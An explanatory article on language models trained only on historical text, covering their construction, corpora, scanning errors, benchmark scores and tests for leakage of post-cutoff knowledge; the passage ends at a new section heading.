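# Language models trained only on historical text, and what they show about past values

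## What is a language model trained only on historical text?

A historical language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1875, 1913 or the end of 1930. Unless some of its texts are misdated, it contains nothing from later years, so a model that stops at 1913 has no information about the world wars, the atomic bomb or the internet. Its output also tends to reflect the moral and political judgments of the books and newspapers it was trained on. Historians, psychologists and AI safety researchers are therefore interested in the models' output on women, race, empire or religion, and in how much of it comes from the date of the text. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls them "vintage" models, other makers call them "time-locked" or "historically bounded", and Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* treats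 the lack of a fixed name as the mark of a new field.

### How a text predictor comes to state opinions

The first and largest stage of building any such model is pretraining. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on billions of tokens, the model can assign sensible probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The fixed body of text used in pretraining is the model's training snapshot, and the cutoff is the date after which no text is meant to be included.

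A model at this point is a base model, which only continues text. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's project trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Given the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", the model continued with streets "filled with protest and petition" and the policies of Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary. The opening didn't mention Palmerston, but he was likely to come up in prose of that time and place. A likely continuation can still be false because, as Evans points out in *Vintage Large Language Models*, pretraining teaches a model to imitate text and doesn't separately teach it to say true things.

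A language model trained on historical text also tends to reproduce the opinions in that text. In old books, a question is usually followed by an answer, so a base model given a question will often continue with the kind of answer found in its training text. It may also continue with more questions or a chapter heading. If most passages on a subject lean towards one view, the likely continuations will too.

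Researchers can word a prompt so that the model has to take a position. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) started from a 1936 poll question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. They turned it into an unfinished sentence with one gap for the verdict and another, after the word "because", for the reason. A model gives a spread of positions on such an item, so they drew many completions, discarded the incoherent or empty ones, and gave preference to the most common position. Anyone who reports "the model's view" has made choices like these, and they matter because a model can give a different verdict when the wording changes in ways that would not affect a person's answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites earlier research that found this.

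Most people encounter language models as chatbots, which require a further stage of training called post-training. Developers train the base model on example questions and answers, or reward outputs that a person or another model scores highly, until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Even for a historical model, the people who write the examples and the people or models that score the outputs are modern. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Language Model from 1913* that ordinary post-training therefore brings back modern language and perspectives, even if the pretraining text contained none. So when a historical chatbot approves or disapproves of working wives, its answer alone doesn't show whether that view came from the old books or from post-training.

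### Expressed values and held ones

Here, "expressed values" means the moral and political judgments in a model's output, whether or not the model holds them. A base model can produce a suffragist's argument in one sample and her opponent's in the next, from the same prompt and parameters, so it would be odd to ask which one it believes.

We also can't infer what people of the period believed from the model's output. Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote down and others then preserved, which covers only part of what people in 1930 believed. Literate and well-connected groups are over-represented in the surviving record. Most mill workers' opinions of their wives' wages, for example, never reached print, and the opinions that did were ones people were willing to express in public.

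### Three ways to get a period voice

Training from scratch is the expensive option, and there are two cheaper ones.

The easiest approach is a role-play prompt, which instructs a modern model to answer as, say, an English schoolmaster of 1913. The prompt changes which continuations are likely, but it leaves the model's parameters and everything it learned in training intact. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say of commercial models that "they cannot forget", and compare them to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot un-know the war that followed. They are economic historians who built a family of models from scratch, so they have a stake in the comparison. Blocking out a list of dated facts would not be enough either. Citing earlier work, Yakura and colleagues note that later knowledge is especially hard to exclude when its link to the question is only causal.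 A model told to stay in 1913 might never mention the Somme but still discuss the European alliances as though they were about to fail.

In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished modern model on a much smaller set of old texts, which changes the model's parameters. This can be inexpensive. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tuned a commercial model on roughly 200 passages from the early twentieth century for $29.50.

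The best-known example is MonadGPT, a modern chatbot fine-tuned on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin. Its model card shows an answer about the solar system that counts six planets, including the Sun, and then adds the Moon. The chatbot's original training data almost certainly mentioned Uranus and Neptune many times. Fine-tuning made the seventeenth-century answer more likely without removing the modern one. According to the card, some answers are still in nearly modern English.

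A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters and learns only from old text. Kocur (2026), describing *Wieszcz-XIX*, a project on Polish text up to 1918, writes that such a model has "no posterior knowledge to suppress". Its vocabulary and gaps are those of its sources. Underwood and colleagues call this the only one of their three methods "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". That slightly overstates the case, because a misdated book or a modern librarian's note on a scanned page can carry later material into the corpus, a problem known as leakage. Date filters also can't remove a subtler trace of the present, since, as Evans observes, what later generations stored depended on what they cared about. Still, modern material gets into a from-scratch model by accident, and the model's makers can look for it, whereas it makes up most of a prompted or fine-tuned model.

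The main difficulty in training a model from scratch is getting enough text. Kocur uses a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The annotated corpus of Polish from 1830 to 1918 has about a million words, which by this rule would support a model of around a hundred thousand parameters, far too small to be useful. Developers therefore use large collections of scanned books and newspapers, despite the scanning errors, but their models are still small by present standards. GPT-1914, which Underwood and colleagues tested against the cheaper methods, has 774 million parameters and took eight processors 90 hours to train, at an imputed cost of $1,440. It reproduced period style well, but its passages were less coherent than those of GPT-4o, a commercial model of 2024. This also makes it harder to infer past values from the model's answers, since a muddled answer about working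 wives may be due more to the model's size than to anything people thought in 1914.

### One question, three answers

The following answers to the question "Should a married woman take paid work?" are invented examples to illustrate the difference. Real models' answers may differ less clearly.

- A modern model told to speak as an Englishman of 1913 might write: "A wife's first duty is to her home, though I dare say opinion will alter in the years to come." The verdict suits the period. The second half sounds like someone who knows how things turned out.
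- A modern model fine-tuned on Edwardian prose might write: "A wife may with perfect propriety follow her calling, provided she preserve a just balance between her work and her family." The diction is old, and the thought underneath it would fit a magazine article from the 1990s.
- A model trained from scratch on text up to 1913 might write, on one draw: "If the husband be in work, she does but take the bread from some single woman who has need of it." On another draw it might continue like a medical officer's report on infants in the mill towns, and on a third like a pamphlet demanding that wives keep their own wages.

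With a slightly different prompt, all three models might easily say no, and a study that counted only yes and no answers would find no difference between them. The difference would then be in the reasons they give, what they never mention, and how their answers vary across many samples. For the same reason, a stern, old-fashioned "no" from a chatbot is weak evidence that it lacks later knowledge.

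### Where the idea came from

Scholars were training language models on old text well before anyone thought of asking them for opinions. The early models were mostly versions of BERT, a 2018 design that fills in missing words and turns passages into numbers for other programs to use, but doesn't hold a conversation. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) released BERT and other models trained on about 5.1 billion tokens of English books from 1760 to 1900. *hmBERT* (2022) covered historical text in five languages and was meant for picking out names in old documents. Another model, MacBERTh, covered English from 1450 to 1950.

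Some models trained on historical text were also trained on modern text. The survey *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) notes that the nineteenth-century English models for separate time slices were fine-tuned from a present-day BERT, which had already been trained on modern English. This hardly matters for tagging place names in a newspaper, but it matters a great deal for studying what a period's text says about women.

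The use of a strict cutoff comes largely from forecasting. If a model's training text includes the outcome, the model may be recalling it rather than predicting it. For *Time Machine GPT* (2024), Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues therefore trained a series of small models from scratch, each on text from before a given date. The dates range from 2011 to 2022, according to Kocur. StoriesLM, a family of small BERT models from the same year, was trained on old newspapers with yearly cutoffs, which run from 1900 to 1963 according to Luo and colleagues.

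The chatbot MonadGPT got its conversational ability from fine-tuning. Willison wrote about it in *MonadGPT* in November 2023. In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using historical models as stand-ins for research subjects who are no longer alive. MonadGPT was for a while the closest available model to what they proposed, and Prairie Institute's 2025 *Call for PhD* on "simulating the dead" still uses it as the example of what the supervisors have in mind.

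From 2025, some models combined these two lines of work. They were trained from scratch on old text and could also write at length. GPT-1914 appeared in May 2025, and TimeCapsuleLLM appeared the same year. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues) also trained small models from scratch on historical corpora, to study shifts in meaning without contamination from later text. Models with several billion parameters, some with a chatbot version, followed at the end of 2025 and in 2026.

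### Why 1913 and 1930

Two cutoffs are common, for different reasons. One is 1913, which Luo and colleagues chose because it is the last full year before the First World War. The models of Göttlich, Loibner and Voth start from the same year. The war changed so much that a researcher studying how people saw the future beforehand needs text with no trace of it.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say in *Introducing talkie* that they chose the end of 1930 as their model's cutoff because the public domain in the United States ends there. Treisman (2025), in *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026*, reported that US copyright on thousands of works from 1930 would expire on 1 January 2026. The public domain cutoff moves forward a year every January, so a team that applies the same rule in 2027 will get the end of 1931. Writers label talkie's cutoff "1930", "pre-1930" or "pre-1931",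 and all three mean text up to the end of December 1930.

The First World War and the first national votes for women in Britain and the United States fall between 1913 and 1930. Arguments about working wives that refer to women in wartime munitions factories can appear in a corpus that runs to 1930, but not in one that stops at 1913. Two historical models may therefore give different answers because their training text ends at different dates.

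## Which models have been built, and from what texts?

Historical language models differ in the year their training text stops, their size, their language and how much of the work outsiders can inspect. The table below covers eight that can write prose, six of them in English. The other two are Kocur's Wieszcz-XIX, in Polish, and a model that Liu (2026) describes in *Lüshi-1840*, in Classical Chinese, the language of most formal writing in China for some two thousand years. The sizes and periods for GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox, a chatbot built on Victorian British text, come from Luo and colleagues, who tested both against their own model, TypewriterLM.

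| Model | Makers | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Period of the text | Language | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | Grigorian and Yaghoobian | from 2025 | 16 million to 1.2 billion | 90 GB of text | 1800–1875 | English (London) | base models, dataset |
| Ranke-4B | Göttlich and colleagues | announced late 2025 | 4 billion | 80 billion | up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | English | apparently no model yet |
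| Mr. Chatterbox | Venturella | by April 2026 | 340 million | not given | 1837–1899 | English (British) | chat model |
| GPT-1900 | Hla | by April 2026 | 3.29 billion | about 22 billion, going by a file name | up to 1900 | English | base and chat models |
| talkie | Levine and colleagues | April 2026 | 13 billion | 260 billion | up to the end of 1930 | English | base and chat models, matched modern model |
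| TypewriterLM | Luo and colleagues | by May 2026 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1700–1913 | English | base model, two chat versions, datasets |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Kocur | 2026 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1800–1918 | Polish | base models, corpus, code |
| Lüshi-1840 | Liu | 2026 (paper) | 983 million | 1.24 billion | before 1840 | Classical Chinese | release promised |

GPT-1900 is also called Machina Mirabilis, the title of Hla's post about it. It is a different model from GPT-1914, which Underwood and colleagues tested.

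Ranke-4B doesn't seem to be available to outsiders, so for now apparently only its makers can check what they report about it. The makers, at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, said in their post on the project that they would soon describe the full training pipeline on GitHub. A page called history-llms on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose description matches their work, listed no public collections in May 2026. That is weak evidence, since a group can publish a model without putting it in a collection. But Luo and colleagues, who cite the project, also left it out of a comparison that covered every other English model in the table.

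Outsiders can better investigate a model's surprising answers when its training text is public. If TypewriterLM gives a harsh answer about working wives, a researcher can look for similar passages in its training text, because Luo and colleagues released their data along with the models. Kocur also published lists of the documents that the project threw out, with the reasons. Levine and colleagues released talkie's parameters under a permissive licence but not its training text, so an outsider can question the model but can't look up where an answer might have come from.

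Smaller projects keep appearing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* spending about $80 on a 340-million-parameter English model whose training text stops at 1900. Liu lists several releases that have no paper, including a Japanese model with an 1868 cutoff.

Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a twelve-month project, begun in September 2026, to train an open model on the collections that Oxford has digitised. The team plans to publish the model, code and data, along with tests on tasks such as transcribing manuscripts. The project description gives no cutoff date for the texts, so the result may not be a historical language model in the sense used here. The project's main advantage is that scholars have already edited and checked the text, which should make it easier to learn from than raw scans. However, scholarly editions often include a modern editor's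 introduction and notes.

### Why text is the limit

Small models are cheap to train. Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104 of rented time on a single processor, and Liu's model took 21 hours on one. Text is harder to get. Kocur's search of the Internet Archive, a free online library, returned about 358,000 Polish items from 1800 to 1918, and the download ran until no items were left. Unlike web text, which grows every day, the supply of text from before 1913 grows only when somebody scans more of it.

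The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, doubling the size of the model therefore halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A model can be too large for its text to make good use of all its parameters, or too small to learn what the text contains. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is the best balance that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022.

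TypewriterLM falls well short of that if each token counts once. It has 54 billion tokens for 7.24 billion parameters, or about 7.5 tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues made up the difference by repeating the corpus 2.59 times during training, for a total of about 140 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter.

But a repeated token improves a model less than a new one, so the figure of 19 for TypewriterLM makes it look somewhat better trained than it is. Kocur trained the three Polish models on the same text for two passes each, and found that adding parameters improved their predictions about twice as much as the second pass did. By the end, the largest model was noticeably better at predicting its training text than at predicting documents it had never seen. The gap was more than twice as wide as in the two smaller models, which suggests that the largest had begun to memorise its text.

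Liu's Lüshi-1840 had even less training text for its size, with about 1.3 distinct tokens per parameter, or about 6 counting repetition over 4.8 passes. Kocur's largest model has 19.2 distinct tokens per parameter, but only because Kocur kept it so small.

These ratios are rough, because the number of tokens in a text depends on how the software splits it. In Liu's model, each token is a single Chinese character. Kocur's software uses a vocabulary of 8,000 pieces, which splits the whole Polish corpus into 6.7 billion tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 pieces would split it into 5.4 billion.

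The shortage is less severe for English text up to 1930. Talkie has 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters, and Ranke-4B has 80 billion for 4 billion, so both have exactly 20 tokens per parameter. Their makers probably chose the sizes to fit the rule. According to iamwil's summary in *History-LLMs Project*, Ranke-4B's makers had collected 600 billion tokens of dated text but used only 80 billion.

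Levine and colleagues estimate that they could expand their corpus to well over a trillion tokens. By the rule of 20, a trillion tokens would suit a model of about 50 billion parameters. They expect that to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, first, in the summer of 2026, but in September their site still listed it as a plan. Projects with earlier cutoffs or smaller languages run out of text sooner.

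### What scanning does to the text

All the text in these English and Polish corpora originally appeared on paper. Most of it was digitized with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. OCR works well on clean pages with simple layouts, but often not on worn type, narrow columns or pages with illustrations. Levine and colleagues show a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which OCR turned the description of the people's clothing into "a l^^ely e^merald ^reen coloi".

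To measure the damage, they trained models on the same pre-1931 texts in different transcriptions. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleaning by a program that finds and removes common patterns of error raised this to about 70%. These results come from a launch announcement that gives little detail on the method, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the gap is large.

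The gap is plausible given how pretraining works. A reader sees that "^reen" is "green", but the model receives an odd string of fragments with little connection to other uses of the word. It then uses some of its limited capacity to predict scanning errors. When text is scarce, developers also can't simply replace a garbled page with a clean one.

Newer OCR systems built on modern AI models make fewer mistakes, but when they can't read something, they may fill the gap with a plausible guess. Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages, which would defeat the purpose of the cutoff. The team is therefore developing its own OCR system for old print and plans to transcribe the whole corpus again.

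Kocur's audit of the Polish corpus suggests that text in the wrong order is a bigger problem than misread letters. Simple checks, such as looking for digits inside words or for long words without vowels, put the share of corrupted words in the scanned text at about 1.6%. Kocur then tried to correct twenty short passages by hand. In eleven of them, the software had misread fewer than 1% of the characters. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had read straight across two newspaper columns or jumped into a neighbouring article mid-sentence. Pattern-based cleaning can't fix this, since each line looks fine on its own. Twenty passages are a small sample, and one person corrected them without seeing the original pages. But if a similar share of the whole corpus is affected, much of the text the Polish models learned from doesn't follow from one line to the next.

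Cleaning also changes what the corpus is about. Kocur's program dropped lines in which too few of the words were made of letters. These were about 10% of the lines but contained 52% of the digits, so price lists and tables are much rarer in the training text than they were in print. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with OCR quality scores above 92, and removed paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. Both steps are reasonable if the goal is readable prose, but they favour well-printed books over cheap ones and long paragraphs over quick exchanges of dialogue.

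### What the corpora contain

TypewriterLM was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard Library's collections, which account for 97.7% of the tokens. Books from the British Library account for another 1.7%. The remaining 0.6% or so includes debates in Parliament, trials at the Old Bailey (London's central criminal court), papers of the Royal Society and a few small collections of dialogues and pamphlets. There is no newspaper collection. Luo and colleagues added the small sources for variety but didn't study how the mix affects the model. A large effect from about 0.6% of the tokens would be surprising.

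The Harvard books lean towards American publications. Most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so much of it was already decades old by the model's 1913 cutoff. On whether a married woman should take paid work, for example, the training text probably contains more from Queen Victoria's lifetime than from the suffrage campaigns of the 1900s.

Talkie's corpus is more varied. Levine and colleagues list books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, but don't give the share of each. The difference in sources makes the two models harder to compare. If talkie's answers are more tolerant of working wives than TypewriterLM's, the reason may be that opinion changed between 1913 and 1930, or that newspapers discussed the subject differently from the books Harvard chose to keep.

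The Polish corpus consists mostly of newspapers and magazines, whose single issues make up 94% of the scanned documents and 81% of the scanned text. Nearly four fifths of the whole corpus comes from the digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. As a result, 62% of the scanned documents come from places that belonged to Austria-Hungary in 1914 and only 23% from the Russian Empire. Kocur had also wanted the press holdings of the Polish National Library, but its server blocked access to the text when the project was collecting its data.

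Lüshi-1840 didn't need OCR, because volunteers and scholars had already typed out a large body of old Chinese literature. Liu started with 14,934 books from two open collections and kept 12,262 after removing duplicates and books that seemed too late or that nobody could date. The remaining books include many official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scriptures. Twentieth-century editors added the punctuation, which most of the original texts lacked.

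In training, Liu also gave the religious canons half their natural weight and included some of the oldest texts up to two and a half times in each pass. Other makers may do something similar without saying so. Such choices are reasonable, but they mean that a model's maker partly determines the balance of views in its training text.

### How capable the models are

Luo and colleagues ran seven base models, five historical and two modern, through three standard multiple-choice tests. The two ARC tests contain school science questions, some easy and some hard. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. Random guessing would give a score of about 25% on each test.

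| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
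| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The three smallest historical models do no better than guessing on the harder science questions, and TimeCapsuleLLM does barely better than guessing on HellaSwag. Talkie does best of the five, but it only roughly matches GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, with more than eight times as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small model by the standards of 2026, scores far higher than all of them.

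Some of this gap comes from the tests, which use modern English. To find out how much, Luo and colleagues first removed the HellaSwag questions that depended on knowledge from after 1800. That hardly changed any score. They then had a modern model rewrite about 2,000 of the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth.

After the rewrite, TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, which narrowed the gap between them from 30 points to 14. Talkie scored 52%, almost level with Qwen3-4B and well ahead of GPT-2 XL, which had dropped to 41%. A modern model imitated the old style for this test, so real period prose might shift the scores further. But unfamiliar wording seems to lower these models' scores more than unfamiliar subjects do, at least for scenes of cooking, fishing and family life.

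The subject matter of the training text matters more on tests of factual knowledge. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well on language and simple arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its overall deficit. The researchers suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects in the training text account for much of the rest.

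Historical models also answer surprisingly few history questions correctly. Luo and colleagues took 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked several models what each event was and when it happened. A correct answer had to give the right year and at least one true detail that wasn't in the question. On events from before its own cutoff, the chat version of talkie scored 34.5%. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions scored 6.2%, and GPT-1900 scored 5.6%. Mr. Chatterbox answered one question correctly, and TimeCapsuleLLM answered none.

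These scores probably understate what the models contain. Talkie's base model got only 2.9%, but chat training is unlikely to have taught it hundreds of new facts about the past. More likely, the base model often failed to respond to the question at all. A modern model also chose the events and marked the answers, so the test would leave out any it had no record of, such as an affair that filled the newspapers in 1890 but has since been forgotten. Even so, researchers can't assume that the smaller models have any information about, say, a particular suffrage bill.

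The models do much better on text from their own period. Kocur measured this in bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The largest Wieszcz-XIX model scored 1.15 on Polish documents that none of the Wieszcz-XIX models had trained on. Bielik, a modern Polish model with about four times as many parameters, scored 1.57. Part of the advantage may have little to do with history, because nearly all of these documents were scans in the old spelling, and the Wieszcz-XIX models had trained on the same spelling and the same kinds of scanning error.

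Liu's test is harder to explain away like that. Educated men in imperial China had a courtesy name, which others used instead of their given name, and the models had to pick the right one out of four. For people who died before 1800, Lüshi-1840 was right 82% of the time, against 73% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model seven times its size. But on questions about ancient Chinese texts asked in modern Chinese, Lüshi-1840 got only 34%, where guessing would give 25%. A historical model may likewise answer a survey question about married women's work less well if the question uses today's wording rather than that of 1910.

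## Does later knowledge leak in?

A historical language model's cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on its training texts, and some of those dates are wrong. Talkie's text should stop at the end of 1930. When Levine and colleagues asked it who was president of the United States in 1936 and which laws he signed, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three laws of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so his name alone could have been a lucky guess, but the three laws could not, even though the model gave the wrong year for two of them.

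The announcement's text attributes this answer to an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters, but a caption attributes it to the released version, which has 13 billion. Later knowledge leaked into the released version in either case, because the announcement also reports that it has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

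Luo and colleagues found a systematic error in the Harvard collection's catalogue dates that can let in whole modern volumes. For an ordinary book, the catalogue's main date is the year of printing, but for a journal or a series it may be the year the series began. A filter that keeps everything dated 1913 or earlier therefore also keeps volumes printed decades later.

Tracing TypewriterLM's answers back to its training text revealed the error. The model correctly dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

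Old works also pick up later additions. A reprint of an 1850 novel may have a preface from 1950 and footnotes explaining what has changed since. In Lüshi-1840's corpus, Liu found a medical classic that still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Translations cause a similar problem. The library that supplied the clean part of the Polish corpus classifies works by literary period, which doesn't show when they were translated. Kocur found 79 translations in the corpus that are recent enough to be in copyright. The story itself would not reveal that a translation is modern, but the translator may have chosen gentler words for servants, foreigners or wives than a translator in 1890 would have.

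Libraries and scanning companies add text as well. Scanned books may contain web addresses, ownership stamps, shelf marks and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues point out that TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text should end in 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". A model can learn this notice easily because thousands of scans repeat it word for word. The notice doesn't affect what the model writes about women or empire, but it shows that the cleaning missed some later text.

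All these routes run through the pretraining text, and post-training can add more.

### What the filters catch

Each project filters at a different level. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for short runs of words typical of later writing. It accepts or rejects each document as a whole, so it must either discard an old novel that has a modern preface or keep the preface too. They say the classifier was imperfect and that they are developing more advanced ones.

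For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues combined a date filter with rules that delete library stamps, catalogue numbers, donor notes, web addresses, publishers' details from title pages and editors' credits. This removes modern labels while keeping the old books that carry them. However, a 1960s volume wrongly dated 1789 still gets through, because it looks like any other book once the labels are gone.

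Ranke-4B's makers filter texts mainly by date. They drop a text if its source marks the publication year as uncertain, and if several years are possible they use the latest. During training they also check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and not from after it. Using the latest year would catch a late volume of a long-running series, but only if the catalogue gives that year. Göttlich and colleagues say their models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than prompted ones, but their post gives no figures for leakage.

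Kocur's work on the Polish corpus shows how much judgment goes into a filter that searches for modern words. "Hitler" is a safe marker of text from after 1918, but "Stalin" isn't, because it was a surname in the press of 1914. The Polish words for "tank" and "airfield" were already in use by 1918. Mentions of later years are unreliable too. One encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a loan agreement of 1908 correctly mentioned 1968, when the last payment was due. Kocur therefore excluded a document for a single strong marker, but required weaker markers to appear with other signs, such as later spelling.

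The filter removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, though 418 of these were duplicates. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero. Filtering by catalogue date would not have achieved this. The removed documents included 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none of which the date field had flagged.

The fall to zero confirms only that the filter ran, because "Hitler" was one of the words it searched for. Liu makes the same point about a similar result, and therefore searched Lüshi-1840's cleaned corpus again for signs of late text that the cleaning had not used. Liu found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840, prefaces from the 1840s, and notes by Japanese copyists from as late as 1928. The four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the rest.

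### Bits per byte

Researchers can also test the finished model. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dating from 1700 to 2025, and used them to test several models in two ways. The first test measures how well a model predicts a description of each event, without requiring an answer from it.

The researchers give the model the words "What do you think about the following event:", followed by the description and the year. For each token of the description and year, the model has assigned some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on that token is the natural logarithm of the probability with the sign reversed, in units called nats. A token with a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Adding up the losses gives a total for the event, which the researchers convert as follows:

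bits per byte = summed loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Dividing by the length in bytes, roughly one per letter in English, allows comparison between long and short descriptions, and between models that split text into tokens differently.

A 100-byte description with a summed loss of 111 nats has a score of 111 ÷ (0.693 × 100), or about 1.6 bits per byte. This is equivalent to the model giving each byte a probability of about one in three. With a summed loss of 79 nats, the score would be 1.14, equivalent to a probability of nearly one in two. These scores match talkie's averages for events after and before its cutoff, respectively.

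| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (modern) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |

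Every model predicts events after its cutoff less well than earlier ones, as it should. But the highest ratio is from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, so a high ratio doesn't show that a model is historical. Llama's ratio compares events before its 2023 cutoff with events after it. Only 38 events fall in the later group, so a few with unusual names or wording could change the ratio noticeably. Talkie's later group has more than a thousand events, spread over 95 years.

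The ratio also can't rank the historical models by how much later knowledge leaked into them. TimeCapsuleLLM has a low ratio, but it predicts even events from before 1875 badly. A model that learned little about its own period has less of an advantage in predicting that period's events, so its ratio can be low without leakage.

The scores for each decade are better evidence, because they compare all the models on the same events. Llama's curve stays roughly flat from the eighteenth century onwards and falls slightly for recent decades. The historical models' curves start to rise around their own cutoffs and stay higher afterwards. If descriptions of twentieth-century events were harder for any model to predict, Llama's curve would rise in the same decades. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise when they tested talkie on events from the *New York Times*.

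The rise may partly reflect vocabulary, since a description of a 1969 event may use words that a model with a 1913 cutoff never saw. Kocur tested this by placing period words and post-1918 words in matching sentences. For the largest Polish model, loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, a gap that two modern Polish models didn't show. The gap is still good evidence of a cutoff, because a model trained on a lot of later text would have learned those words.

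However, an average over a decade can hide a small leak. A few hundred pages about Roosevelt would hardly change talkie's score for the 1930s, yet they could be enough for it to name his laws. So talkie's ratio of 1.41 is compatible with its answer about the New Deal.

### The recall test

The second test is for knowledge of individual facts. It uses the same 1,744-event quiz that showed how little history the models know, this time with events from after each model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues report a strict score, which requires both the right year and a new detail, and a relaxed score, which requires only the detail and so also counts some good guesses.

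Almost nothing from after the cutoffs came up. On the strict score, one version of TypewriterLM reached 0.1%, or one event out of 1,168, and all the other models rounded to zero. On the relaxed score, the chat version of talkie was highest at 0.9%, or about nine events out of 1,025.

These figures mean little without the models' scores on earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM gave no strictly correct answers about later events or earlier ones. It is a weak model, so we can't learn anything about its training text from its zero on later events. Talkie's zero is more informative, because Talkie was strictly correct on 34.5% of events from before its cutoff.

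TypewriterLM falls in between. The version that recalled one later event recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events. If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, that one event would suggest that about 16 had leaked. Leaked events are probably harder to recall, since each would appear in fewer documents, so the number could be higher. This is a rough estimate from a single event, but it shows why a leakage rate of 0.1% is not the share of later events that got into the corpus.

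The test can also miss a leak that other questions reveal. Talkie scored zero on the strict count, although Levine and colleagues had already published its leaked answer about Roosevelt. In an earlier run of the same test, talkie had said that the New Deal began in 1933. A leaked fact may appear in one run but not the next, so researchers who ask each question only once will undercount leaks.

Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as historical models grow. A small model may never learn a fact that appears in three stray documents, but a larger one trained on the same corpus might. The same filters could then seem less effective on a better model.

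### Testing a cutoff when the books have no dates

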